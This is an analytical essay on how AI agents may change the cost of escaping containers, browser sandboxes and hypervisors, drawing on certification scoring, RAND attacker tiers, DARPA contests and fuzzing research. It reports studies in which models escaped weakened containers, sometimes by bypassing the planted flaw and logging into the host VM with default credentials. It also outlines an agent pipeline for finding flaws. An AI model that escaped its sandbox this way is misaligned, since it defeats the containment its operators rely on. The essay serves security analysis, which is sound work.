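# Do automated attackers change the economics of breaking sandboxes and hypervisors?

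## What isolation boundaries are and how the cost of breaking one is reckoned

An isolation boundary is any mechanism meant to stop code on one side from reading or controlling what is on the other. Computers need such boundaries when they run code that their owners did not write and have no reason to trust. That code runs in a restricted environment called a sandbox, and the real machine underneath is called the host. An escape occurs when code from the sandbox runs on the host or reads protected data there.

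Operators generally assume that some flaws remain in their sandboxes. Much of their protection has come from the cost of an escape, which has often taken skilled people months of work. AI agents (language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own) could lower that cost. How much depends on which boundary they attack and which part of the work they make cheaper.

### Where untrusted code runs

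Cloud providers rent the same physical machine to many customers. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, explain that small, short-lived cloud programs are economical only on shared hardware. Colyer (2020), in a summary also titled *Firecracker*, points out that a function on Amazon's Lambda service can use as little as 128 megabytes of memory, so a server with a terabyte has room for about 8,000. A customer who escapes isolation could reach the data of all the others on the machine. The design rules in AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* therefore treat every customer's workload as malicious.

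Web browsers face the same problem on a smaller scale, since most pages contain programs that run on the visitor's computer. AI agents are a newer case. They write and run commands, which could do damage if the agent is mistaken or manipulated, so developers usually confine agents to a sandbox. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that the largest providers typically use the stronger kinds of isolation described below, while much open-source agent software relies on ordinary containers.

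An outside attacker must first get a program to run on a company's machines, but a cloud customer or an AI agent can already run programs there because the service provides for it. Their initial access costs nothing, so the full cost of the attack is the cost of escaping the isolation boundary.

### The ladder of boundaries

Boundaries differ mainly in their attack surface, the code that an attacker inside can reach. The attacker cannot use a flaw in any other code to escape.

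A **container** is a group of processes kept apart by the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices. The container shares this kernel with the host and every other container on the machine. Programs ask the kernel for services through system calls. Linux has about 350 of these, and a flaw in the code behind any of them may let a program escape its container. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) reports that Docker, a widely used container system, blocks only 44 of these calls by default. Operators can block more, but they have to fit the filter to each program. gVisor's developers, who make a rival form of isolation, describe a program confined this way as "only one system call away from host compromise".

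Microsoft does not consider a shared kernel a sufficient boundary between customers who may be hostile to one another. If a process with administrator rights escapes from an ordinary Windows container, it treats the cause as a normal bug, not a security bug. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose guidance Marchand and colleagues cite, recommends at least a hypervisor, with containers as a further layer inside it.

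A **browser sandbox** also relies on the host's kernel, but it allows the code inside it to do much less. Chromium's *Security for Agents*, a guide for AI agents that look for bugs in the browser, describes how Chromium divides its work among several processes. The renderer, which handles a page's content, has one of the strictest sandboxes. The graphics and networking processes have weaker ones, and the central browser process has none. Code that controls the renderer can escape through a flaw in the operating system or in a more privileged process that accepts the renderer's messages. A JavaScript engine restricts what a page's code can do, so a hostile page usually needs one flaw to take over the renderer and another to escape its sandbox.

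A **user-space kernel** places a second kernel between the program and the host. In gVisor, it runs as an ordinary program that intercepts and handles the sandboxed code's system calls. When Anjali and colleagues examined gVisor, it had its own versions of 237 Linux system calls and could use only 53 of the host's, or 68 with one optional networking mode. An attacker would have to exploit both gVisor's kernel and the host's, which share no code.

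A **virtual machine**, or guest, is a simulated computer with its own complete kernel. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, takes control only at certain events, such as when the guest uses a device. A flaw in the guest's kernel therefore does not by itself endanger the host. An attacker inside the guest can still reach the hypervisor and the virtual machine monitor, the part that simulates disks, network cards and other devices. These can be large. By Colyer's figures, the common pairing of the hypervisor KVM with the monitor QEMU has over a million lines of code. gVisor's *Security Model* adds that simulating a device can involve more complicated code than a simple system call, and that the supporting programs on the host often have no sandbox of their own. gVisor's developers have a competing product to promote, but the point applies to any guest-to-host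 escape, because the guest's confinement depends on the security of the code that serves it.

A **microVM** is a virtual machine with very few simulated devices. Amazon's Firecracker, the monitor behind Lambda, has about 50,000 lines of Rust code, a language that prevents many common memory errors. At its release in 2018, it offered guests a network device, a storage device and a one-button keyboard. A separate program puts Firecracker in a restrictive sandbox before the guest starts, so an attacker who took over the monitor would still have to escape that sandbox. KVM, which is part of the host's kernel, remains exposed.

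All of these designs leave the physical processor open to attack. Some processor flaws let one program infer another's data from side effects such as timing, and gVisor's developers acknowledge that their software offers little protection against them. Virtual machines also offer little protection unless the host's kernel, hypervisor or hardware has specific defences.

The order of the ladder is easier to defend than the distance between its rungs. Anjali and colleagues compared three of the designs with an unconfined Linux process, and their two measures point in different directions:

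| Platform | Host system calls allowed, of about 350 | Share of host kernel code executed in four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux process | all | 7.83% |
| Linux container | all but 44 | 11.23% |
| gVisor | 53 or 68 | 11.31% |
| Firecracker | 36 | 9.59% |

Firecracker and gVisor permit far fewer system calls than a container does. This understates how much stricter they are, because an attacker can use those calls only after taking over gVisor's kernel or the Firecracker process. Yet both systems caused the host to execute more kernel code than an unconfined process did. *Measuring container security* (Edge, 2018) reports a similar finding by James Bottomley's team at IBM, that Docker used only about 10–30% more of the kernel's functions than containers wrapped in light virtual machines did.

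Both sets of tests used well-behaved programs, so they show which code normal work uses, while an attacker will look for code that normal work avoids. Bottomley, whose employer was developing its own container technology, acknowledged that his measure also ignores how exploitable each flaw is. The permitted calls are probably a better guide to what an attacker can reach, though a single complicated call may contain more flaws than several simple ones. Neither measure estimates the price of an escape.

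### The stages of an escape

Breaking an isolation boundary begins with finding a flaw. The search usually produces a proof of concept, a short program that demonstrates the flaw, often by causing a crash. Chromium's developers distinguish this from an exploit, which uses the flaw to achieve a malicious goal. Turning a proof of concept into an exploit is a separate task, and it sometimes fails because the flaw gives the attacker too little control.

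In *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)*, a talk from the defenders' side, Gough notes that attackers have to combine several bugs into an exploit chain to get from a web page to the rest of the computer. One chain against Chrome in 2012 used roughly 10 distinct bugs, according to the Chromium Blog (2012).

The attacker must then make the exploit reliable. A failed attempt can crash the sandbox or the host, which alerts the operator and may end the attack. Marchand and colleagues saw this when they had newer models make long attempts to escape deliberately weakened containers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed 14 times, and each time the sandbox had stopped responding. For the three other models whose failures they examined, the sandbox had stopped responding in 47% to 65% of failures. The models had often run a destructive exploit but could not control its effects.

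The amount of work in the first stage depends on whether the flaw is already known. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. An N-day is a flaw that has been disclosed or fixed but remains on systems that have not been updated. An attacker has to discover a zero-day. For an N-day, the attacker only needs a machine that still has the flaw, and may have a public description to work from.

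Even when the flaws are known, working out which one applies takes effort. Marchand and colleagues measured this by telling two models which weakness a container had. When the token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt) was below about 100,000 tokens, the hint greatly sped up both models. With larger budgets, the hint still helped Claude Opus 4.5, roughly doubling its success on hard tasks, but GPT-5 did about as well without it. The effort of finding a flaw relative to exploiting it therefore varies from one attacker to another, even on the same target.

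### A simple cost model

Suppose each escape attempt costs *c* and independently succeeds with probability *p*. An attacker then needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost per success is *c*/*p*. If an escape is worth *V*, the attack is profitable on average when *V* exceeds *c*/*p*.

A hypothetical team of specialists costs $150,000 for six months and has an even chance of producing a working escape. Its expected spend is $150,000 / 0.5, or $300,000 per escape. If the team cares only about money, it would not attack a target worth $250,000, because an attempt would cost $150,000 and return $125,000 on average. It would attack a target worth $400,000, since the average return would be $200,000.

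Now suppose that an agent costs $2,000 per attempt and succeeds once in 50 attempts. It is far less likely than the team to succeed on any one try, but its expected cost is $100,000 per escape. That cost would match the team's if the agent succeeded only once in 150 attempts. The attack can also take less time, because an attacker with enough computing power can run 50 agents at once, whereas the team needs a year on average if it makes its attempts one after another.

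These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is least reliable for the strongest boundaries. If a hypervisor has no flaw that the model can find, *p* is zero and further attempts only add cost. A complete value of *c* also includes the cost of computers, failed experiments and any human time spent checking the agent's results.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues made a calculation of this kind for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. In October 2025 they ran GPT-5 against simulated copies of 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. A run cost $1.22 on average, and two runs each produced a profitable exploit. The cost per success was $1,738 and the average revenue was $1,847, for a profit of $109. They expected the success rate, *p*, to rise as models improved and as attackers learned to skip unpromising contracts. They also expected the cost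 per run, *c*, to fall, because the median number of tokens per successful exploit had dropped by 70% over four generations of Claude models. These figures don't apply to hypervisors, because a contract's code and balance are public and a simulator can confirm a theft immediately.

The low success rate in that experiment illustrates the rule in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) that attacks on a mass scale must be profitable on average, including all the attempts that yield nothing.

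An exploit can also work on more than one machine, which raises *V*. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* describes a model by Carlini and colleagues that multiplies the profit per victim by the number of victims and subtracts the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. When that cost is high, only widely used software is worth attacking. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, found behaviour consistent with this in data on two million attack signatures. Mass attackers preferred simple flaws, tended to use only one per software version and were slow to adopt new ones. Cheaper development would weaken each of those habits and make less common software worth attacking too.

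### The cheapest route

In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) gives two rules for combining costs. If an attack requires several steps, their costs add up. If the attacker can choose among routes, the attack costs as much as the cheapest one.

Under the addition rule, automating a stage can save no more than that stage costs. Suppose the team's $300,000 consists of $120,000 for finding flaws, $90,000 for turning them into exploits, $60,000 for chaining and $30,000 for reliability. If machines found flaws for nothing, an escape would still cost $180,000. Defences that add friction make a step more tedious and so more expensive, while a hard barrier blocks a whole class of attack unless the attacker pays for another flaw.

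Under the cheapest-route rule, a boundary's strength matters only up to the price of the next cheapest way in. If an attacker can get an administrator's password for $40,000, a fall in the price of an escape from $300,000 to $60,000 makes no difference to that attacker, but a fall to $30,000 does. An operator who raises the price of an escape from $300,000 to $600,000 gains nothing until the password is harder to get. Schneier stresses that the comparison has to include only routes open to the attacker in question. A criminal group may be able to bribe an employee, but an agent confined to a sandbox probably cannot.

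Agents look for the easier route. While developing their tests, Marchand and colleagues found four unintended ways out. In two of them, the models ignored the planted flaw and logged in to the surrounding virtual machine with default credentials.

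## Security assumptions that were set with human attackers in mind

Engineers and certifiers have usually judged an isolation boundary by the effort needed to break it. Because they assumed human attackers, they measured that effort in months of work, skill level and team size. The rules laboratories use to certify kernels and hypervisors include these measures, as does a set of attacker tiers written for AI companies.

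### The work factor

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) describes the work factor principle, which compares the resources needed to get around a protection mechanism with those of a likely attacker. Its example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possible values. A person typing one guess every ten seconds without a break would need about 53 days to try them all, so the password might be adequate. A large computer making a million guesses a second would finish in under half a second.

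Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of the principle and kept it apart from their eight main rules of design, as one of two ideas from physical security that apply only imperfectly to computers. The time needed to guess a password can be calculated, but many protection mechanisms have no list of keys to work through. An attacker has to wait for the hardware to fail or search for a mistake in the implementation, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate reliably how long either would take. According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, "tiger teams" in the early 1970s had repeatedly found flaws that let them into computer systems, but there was too little experience to turn such results into estimates of effort.

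A sandbox escape is the kind of attack researchers warned about, because the effort it takes depends on a search for errors. Certifiers have still had to quantify that effort.

### How the Common Criteria rate an attack

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating product security. Evaluators use a method in the standard's manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), to rate the "attack potential" that an attack requires. They award points for five factors and add them up.

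| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three 10; four 13; five 15; six 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 |

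Elapsed time is the time needed to find the flaw, develop the attack and carry it out. Expertise means general skill with a type of product or attack, while knowledge of the target means information about the particular product. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access to the product, how many copies they need, and how likely they are to be detected.

The total determines a rating, which limits the certificate the product can receive. Vulnerability analysis has five levels, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

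| Points for a successful attack | Attack potential required | Highest level the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

A product can therefore pass at the top level with a flaw that the evaluators know about, as long as exploiting it would score at least 25 points. They record the flaw as a "residual vulnerability", meaning that the attacker assumed in the certification would lack the means to exploit it.

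The manual describes the point values as "not mathematically proven". Evaluators may choose values between those listed, and certification authorities may adjust the table for a particular technology.

Laboratories have certified isolation boundaries at the high end of this scale. A separation kernel is a small operating-system core that divides one computer into isolated compartments. NIAP, the American certification body, set requirements for such kernels in its *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007). Only one operating system, INTEGRITY-178, ever met them, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber security robustness of an embedded computing system*. It did so in 2008, after the US National Security Agency tested whether it could resist attackers with high attack potential. In an interview with VITA Technologies,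 Kleidermacher, speaking for the vendor, said the agency's experts get the source code "and try their best to find vulnerabilities".

A recent example is pKVM, a hypervisor that isolates sensitive workloads on Android devices. Google's *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* announced in August 2025 that pKVM had reached Level 5 of SESIP, the highest level in this certification scheme for connected devices. Level 5 incorporates AVA_VAN.5, according to Google's statement in SecurityWeek's *Google Says Android pKVM Earns Highest Level of Security Assurance*. DEKRA, the laboratory that did the evaluation, describes the standard in *Strengthening Digital Trust for IoT Devices* (2025) as resistance to highly skilled, well-funded attackers with advanced tools and "significant time".

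### Which rows an agent changes

**Elapsed time** is the row most exposed to automation. The table scores how long an attack takes, regardless of how many attackers share the work. If 50 agents split a search and finish in a week, the attack gets 1 point for time, but it would get 19 if one person did the same work in 50 weeks. A large human team could also shorten the search, but the table has no row for team size. Several proficient people still count as "proficient", and the 8 points for multiple experts apply only when an attack needs different fields of expertise. This omission did little harm while large teams of capable attackers were rare.

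If the agent supplies the expertise, the **Expertise** score depends on how much its operator needs to know. The manual already recognises a similar case, in which other people create and freely distribute attack tools that need little skill to use. An operator who can only start the agent and read the result is a layman, which scores 0 points. If someone has to choose promising code, correct the agent's mistakes and repair its exploit, the attack still requires an expert.

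**Knowledge of the target** changes less. An agent has no special access to a company's private design documents, though it may be able to work out part of a design from the finished program. It would then need time instead of secret knowledge. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, similarly asks whether reverse engineering should count towards time so that evaluators need not rate knowledge separately. For open-source software such as KVM, Firecracker or pKVM, this row usually adds nothing to the rating because the design is public.

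**Window of opportunity** depends on the target. An attacker can install most virtualization software at home, study it for as long as necessary, and then use the finished exploit during brief access to the real system. Agents add little in that case, and they may do worse on a live target, where many clumsy attempts increase the risk of detection. However, their speed can make some attacks feasible that were previously too slow. The manual gives the example of a key that changes every week when the attack takes two weeks, which makes the attack infeasible. It would become feasible for an agent that needed only two days.

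**Equipment** is the only row where an agent could raise the score. The manual counts hundreds of linked PCs as specialised equipment, worth 4 points, and a large fleet of agents may need comparable computing power. Equipment counts as bespoke, worth 7 points, if it is very expensive or its distribution is restricted. A model released only to selected customers would arguably qualify.

Ratings for software boundaries depend mainly on human effort, although time and expertise account for at most 27 of the 57 points in the full table. The other three rows are worth little or nothing for an open-source hypervisor that anyone can install on an ordinary computer, so 27 is close to the highest possible total. To reach the 25 points that AVA_VAN.5 requires, an attack on such a hypervisor must take one expert more than six months, or experts in several fields more than five months.

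Suppose that the easiest known attack on such a hypervisor would take an expert seven months. It scores 19 for time and 6 for expertise, a total of 25, so the product can meet AVA_VAN.5. If an agent reduces the time to three months but still needs an expert's guidance, the score falls to 16 and the product can meet only AVA_VAN.3. If the agent needs a week and a proficient operator, the score for time and expertise falls to 4. Counting a restricted model as bespoke equipment would bring the total to 11, enough for AVA_VAN.2.

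Those 7 points for equipment would not last long. ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, expects that open-weight models, which anyone can download, may match today's most advanced models within 9 to 12 months. If they do, the same attack would score between 4 and 8, depending on the computing power it needed, and the hypervisor would fail at every level.

A device that relies less on the time and expertise an attack requires would hold up much better. An attack that needs sensitive design information, difficult access and bespoke equipment scores 24 even if an agent reduces the points for time and expertise to zero. Smartcards are closer to this case than hypervisors are.

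Easier attacks also matter for the residual vulnerabilities in products that have already passed evaluation. These flaws are already known, and only the assumed difficulty of exploiting them kept them from counting against the product. The manual covers this in one situation, when evaluators assess a combination of certified components. They may normally skip flaws that were public before a component's own evaluation, but they have to look again if the attack potential required has clearly fallen "significantly", for instance because of a new technology. A capable agent would seem to be such a technology.

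### What certifiers changed in 2025 and 2026

The proposal that comes closest to changing the scale is from GlobalPlatform, an industry body that certifies secure components in phones and other devices. GlobalPlatform rates attacks with a smartcard version of the Common Criteria method. O'Donoghue, who chairs its group of attack experts, objects that this version concentrates on physical attacks and barely considers attacks made of several parts. He also objects that it is a poor fit for connected devices, because a remote attack can spread to many of them.

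In May 2026 the group was drafting ratings for software. The draft still defines its three levels of resistance by the attacker's expertise and time, from little expertise and limited time to high expertise and significant time. It lists "Agentic AI (new topic)" under time but assigns it no points yet.

Elsewhere the established factors remain. The EU's current rules for smartcards, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), use elapsed time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment. The programme of the international Common Criteria conference, ICCC (2026), included a keynote on modernising the standard "in the Age of AI" and a talk by an Italian official on rethinking its certifications. A workshop at the same conference, ICCC's *AVA_VAN in Practice* (2026), still taught developers to expect tests against Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High attack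 potential. The programme also mentions a new edition of the standard and its manual, CC/CEM 2026, which certifiers could use to revise the table.

Some other work on AI and certification addresses different problems. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026) describes an international project to apply attack potential to products that contain deep learning, so the AI is the target. ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (2026) is about how laboratories use AI. Evaluations have to be reproducible, which limits how far a laboratory can rely on such tools.

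In April 2026, CERT-EU, which supports the EU's own institutions, reported in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that it had built and tested an AI-powered system for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. This changes how the agency looks for flaws, but it does not affect how a certifier scores them.

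The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promises an EU capacity for evaluating AI models in 2027, whose work must include cybersecurity. Certifiers could use the results to decide how many points to assign an agent, but the plan was not written for that purpose.

### RAND's attacker tiers

The American research organisation RAND described attackers more directly in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to protect the files that contain a trained AI model. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and defined five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each matched to the security level needed to stop an operation of that size.

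| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Other resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one, with limited professional expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | none in place beforehand |
| OC2 | one, broadly capable | several weeks | up to $10,000 | personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million | major attack infrastructure |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | a year | up to $10 million | vast infrastructure and state support |
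| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion | state infrastructure built over decades |

OC3 also includes insiders, who have less skill and money than a criminal syndicate but already have access to the organisation. An agent running in a company's sandbox resembles them in already having access.

Each higher tier assumes more people, time and money, but agents could let an attacker have one without the others. One person with $1 million to spend on computing has the budget of OC3 and the staff of OC1. The definitions allow for this, because they cover any operation "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the team described. If one person with agents performs as well as ten professionals, the operation belongs in OC3. The examples given for each tier would then be misleading. A company that prepared only for OC2 because it thought no criminal syndicate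 was interested in it could face an OC3 attack from an individual.

Agents cannot replace everything in the upper tiers, because legal cover, intercepted communications and recruited human sources come from states. These matter greatly for stealing a model from a well-guarded company, but less for escaping a sandbox that already runs the attacker's code.

RAND's researchers warned that their ratings of what each tier of attacker can do reflected what was feasible at the time, which might change substantially. They also cautioned against using the full price of an exploit to judge what a state can do. Even if an attack on Chrome costs $500,000 to develop, a state that already has one can use it again for much less.

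The tiers have not changed since. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended RAND's framework from model files to research know-how and reproduced all five definitions with the same staffing, time periods and budgets. It added AI to the routes by which secrets could leak, such as a coding assistant that reveals restricted work to the wrong employee, but its definitions of the attackers do not account for AI assistance.

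### The scarce-skill premise

Both systems depend on the unstated assumption that **few people can break a strong isolation boundary, so only a few targets face a serious attempt at any one time.** The Common Criteria could leave out team size because large expert teams were uncommon. RAND's researchers estimated that the leading cyber powers could each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserved OC5 for a handful of top-priority cases. An ordinary company could reasonably hope that nobody would assign such a team to attack it.

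RAND rated the chance that a single operation succeeds, and pointed out that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of operations. If each attempt has a 2% chance and the attempts are independent, ten of them give an 18% chance of at least one success, and 100 give 87%. More attempts can therefore make a boundary much less safe even if no attacker becomes more skilled.

The premise is false if people with no experience of sandbox or hypervisor escapes can use an agent to produce working ones, and if making more attempts takes only more computing power. Tests should measure how often agents succeed without expert help, and whether repeated attempts succeed on targets where the first one failed. A hundred copies of one model may all make the same mistake, which would make them far less useful than a hundred specialists.

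ENISA judges that skilled security experts can achieve results with existing models comparable to those of the most advanced ones. If so, skill would remain scarce, but each expert could attack more targets.

### The limited-patience premise

The other assumption is that **an attacker who faces enough tedious work will give up or turn to something easier.** Much of the protection that friction provides, unlike that of hard barriers, depends on this assumption, as did the four-letter password at a terminal.

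The Common Criteria manual defines attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, and notes that a capable attacker with little motivation may not use those capabilities. But its points table has no row for motivation, which the manual describes as hard to quantify. The table's time scale also stops at six months, so a flaw that takes seven months to exploit gets the same time score as one that takes five years. Allodi and colleagues found that mass attackers prefer simple flaws, which suggests that motivation has often limited what human attackers do.

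The assumption that attackers will run out of patience may not hold for machines. Inoue and Fry (2026) write in *Comparing the Cognitive Vulnerabilities of Human Pen-Testers to an LLM* that AI tools can work continuously, faster than human teams and at less expense. An agent does not get bored, but it can still lose track of its progress, repeat a failed approach or stop too soon. It also costs money for as long as it runs, so its operator's budget limits how long it can keep trying, as patience does for a human attacker.

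Tedious defences still protect the boundary against an attacker that never gives up if agents' success levels off early as their token budgets grow. If success keeps rising, those defences only make attacks more expensive, and their value depends on how much each extra hour of work costs.

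## How machines find flaws, from the 2016 competition to language models

Engineers have worked for more than a decade to automate the search for flaws, the first stage of an escape. Much of the public evidence about what their systems found and how much it cost to find comes from two US government competitions and the AI company Anthropic.

### Purpose-built programs, 2016

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013. Teams had to build "cyber reasoning systems" that would, without human help, find flaws in other programs, prove that the flaws were real and defend against them. Trail of Bits, a competitor, described the June 2015 qualifying round in *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015). Every team received the same 131 programs, all built for the contest, and the seven best systems advanced.

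DARPA's official archive, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, records that the final on 4 August 2016 lasted 96 rounds, or a little over nine hours. Each system received flawed programs, repaired its own copies and attacked the copies its opponents were running. The programs came in compiled form and ran on DECREE, an operating system made for the contest, so success did not mean that a system could handle commercial software.

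DARPA (2016) named Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, as the winner. Communications of the ACM reports that it scored 270,042 points and that the highest and lowest scores were less than 11% apart. Availability acted as a multiplier, so a system lost points whenever its programs stopped working properly. In *the only winning move*, an analysis of the contest data, fuzyll (2016) notes that Mayhem did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds, almost a third of the final, because it was receiving data too slowly. Mayhem still won, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the machines found flaws.

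Mayhem then played against human experts in the tournament at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The organisers had adapted the event to suit it. According to Legitimate Business Syndicate's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores*, every program ran on DECREE, the kind of target Mayhem was built for, and the human teams got the same programming interface as the machine, so they could build their own tools for it. Mayhem finished last of 15 with 72,047 points, close to the 73,368 of the team above it but far below the winners' 113,555 (Legitimate Business Syndicate, 2016). The organisers noted that it had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game.

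Mike Walker, who ran the programme, claimed only that the contest gave "clear proof of principle" for automated defence at machine speed (DARPA, 2016).

### Open-source code, 2025

DARPA returned to the idea in 2023 with the AI Cyber Challenge, which it ran with ARPA-H, a government agency for health research. This time the systems could use language models, and they had to search real open-source software written in C and Java for flaws. Forty-two teams competed for seven places in the final. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the finalists' code and the organisers' records in *SoK*. In August 2025 the seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in language-model credits.

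Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, and found one real flaw in the database program SQLite (DARPA, 2024). The share of planted flaws found rose from 37% to 86%. Better systems explain only part of that increase, because DARPA also relaxed the conditions. Semifinalists had to work in a tightly constrained environment, while finalists managed their own cloud infrastructure.

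The finalists also had help that an attacker might lack. Thirty of the 63 flaws were in code changes that the organisers told the systems to inspect, and the changes containing planted flaws were only 163 to 1,407 lines long. The organisers also supplied harnesses, small programs that feed test input to a particular part of the software. A system needed only an input that made the program misbehave, for instance by crashing, to get credit for a flaw. In 2016 the systems had to attack their opponents' programs with exploits, so the later contest covered less of the work of an attack, though its targets were more realistic.

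**Neither contest had hypervisors among its targets.** The 24 projects that Zhang and colleagues list for the 2025 final include the download tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and several libraries for reading images and documents. Like a virtual machine monitor, this software processes untrusted input. But the contests did not test whether a machine could analyse simulated devices or find a flaw that an attacker could reach from inside a guest.

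DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. According to the results slides in its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, this is the cost of one success of any kind: a demonstrated flaw, a patch, an assessment of someone else's bug report, or a bundle linking such items. It is therefore not the cost of finding a new flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, 54 planted and 18 real. This figure includes the cost of patches and of several teams finding the same flaw, so one system working alone might have cost less. It excludes the cost of developing the systems.

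Reliability decided much of the final ranking. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to 219.4 for Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues found that Team Atlanta built most of its lead after close competitors' systems had stopped working. Another system produced over 1,200 proofs of the same flaw, then crashed because it ran out of resources. An attacker that runs unattended needs reliable software as much as it needs a capable model.

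Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of the contest required language models. They ran an ordinary fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large amounts of generated input and watches for crashes, for up to six hours on each harness that could reach a planted flaw. In three runs it found 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where the input often had to follow more complicated rules. Choosing those harnesses in advance gave the fuzzer an advantage, but the finalists still found at least 20 flaws that it missed, since they found 54 in total.

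### Why each further flaw costs more to fuzz

Fuzzing was the main automated way to find flaws before language models. Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing* that Google had used more than 25,000 machines to fuzz software since 2016 and had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects.

Böhme and Falk asked what an attacker or defender gets by adding machines. They collected more than four years' worth of processor time from tests of almost 300 programs with two popular fuzzers. Their answer depends on whether the flaws are already known:

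- To find the same flaws in half the time, a fuzzer needs twice as many machines.
- To find more flaws in the same time, it needs to multiply its machines again for each one.

Suppose *b* new flaws are found each time the number of machines doubles. Finding *n* more flaws then takes 2^(*n*/*b*) times as many machines. If *b* is 1, finding five more flaws takes 32 times as many machines, and finding ten more takes 1,024 times as many.

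This happens because the flaws a fuzzer finds first tend to be those that many different inputs trigger, and the remaining ones are rarer. Doubling the number of inputs makes the fuzzer likely to find flaws that are up to twice as rare. If the flaws are spread fairly evenly between common and very rare, each doubling uncovers about the same number.

The pattern favours whoever has already fuzzed the most and fixed the bugs they found. In Böhme and Falk's hypothetical example, Google finds nothing more with 25,000 machines, then runs 100 times as many for a month and finds and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker using the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find at most five more.

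The example goes well beyond the measurements. Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by rescaling the timing of recorded tests, by a factor of about a thousand at most, and assumed that the machines would share their discoveries without overhead. Real machines would be less efficient, so the true cost should be higher. The evidence on flaws is also thinner than the evidence on how much code the fuzzers reached, because it comes partly from a set of 25 programs with known flaws.

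### One agent per file

The results Anthropic published in spring 2026 came from agents that read source code as well as running it. In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, a number equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025.

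A month later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, described a stronger model, which Anthropic initially gave only to selected companies and open-source developers. Their method was simple:

1. The model ranks every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. Code that handles data from the internet would rank high.
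2. Separate agents take one file each, starting with the most promising. Each works in a container with no internet access and has the project's source code and a running copy of the program.
3. The agent reads the code, forms a hypothesis about a possible flaw and tests it on the running program. It ends by reporting either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with a proof of concept.
4. Another agent reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and important.

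The people involved wrote a one-paragraph request and then left the agents to work. They concentrated on memory errors, partly because a standard testing tool can confirm them automatically. This greatly affects the cost, because experts have to spend time checking an agent's false alarms. Some isolation flaws are mistakes in the rules about who may do what, and the tool would not confirm these because they don't corrupt memory.

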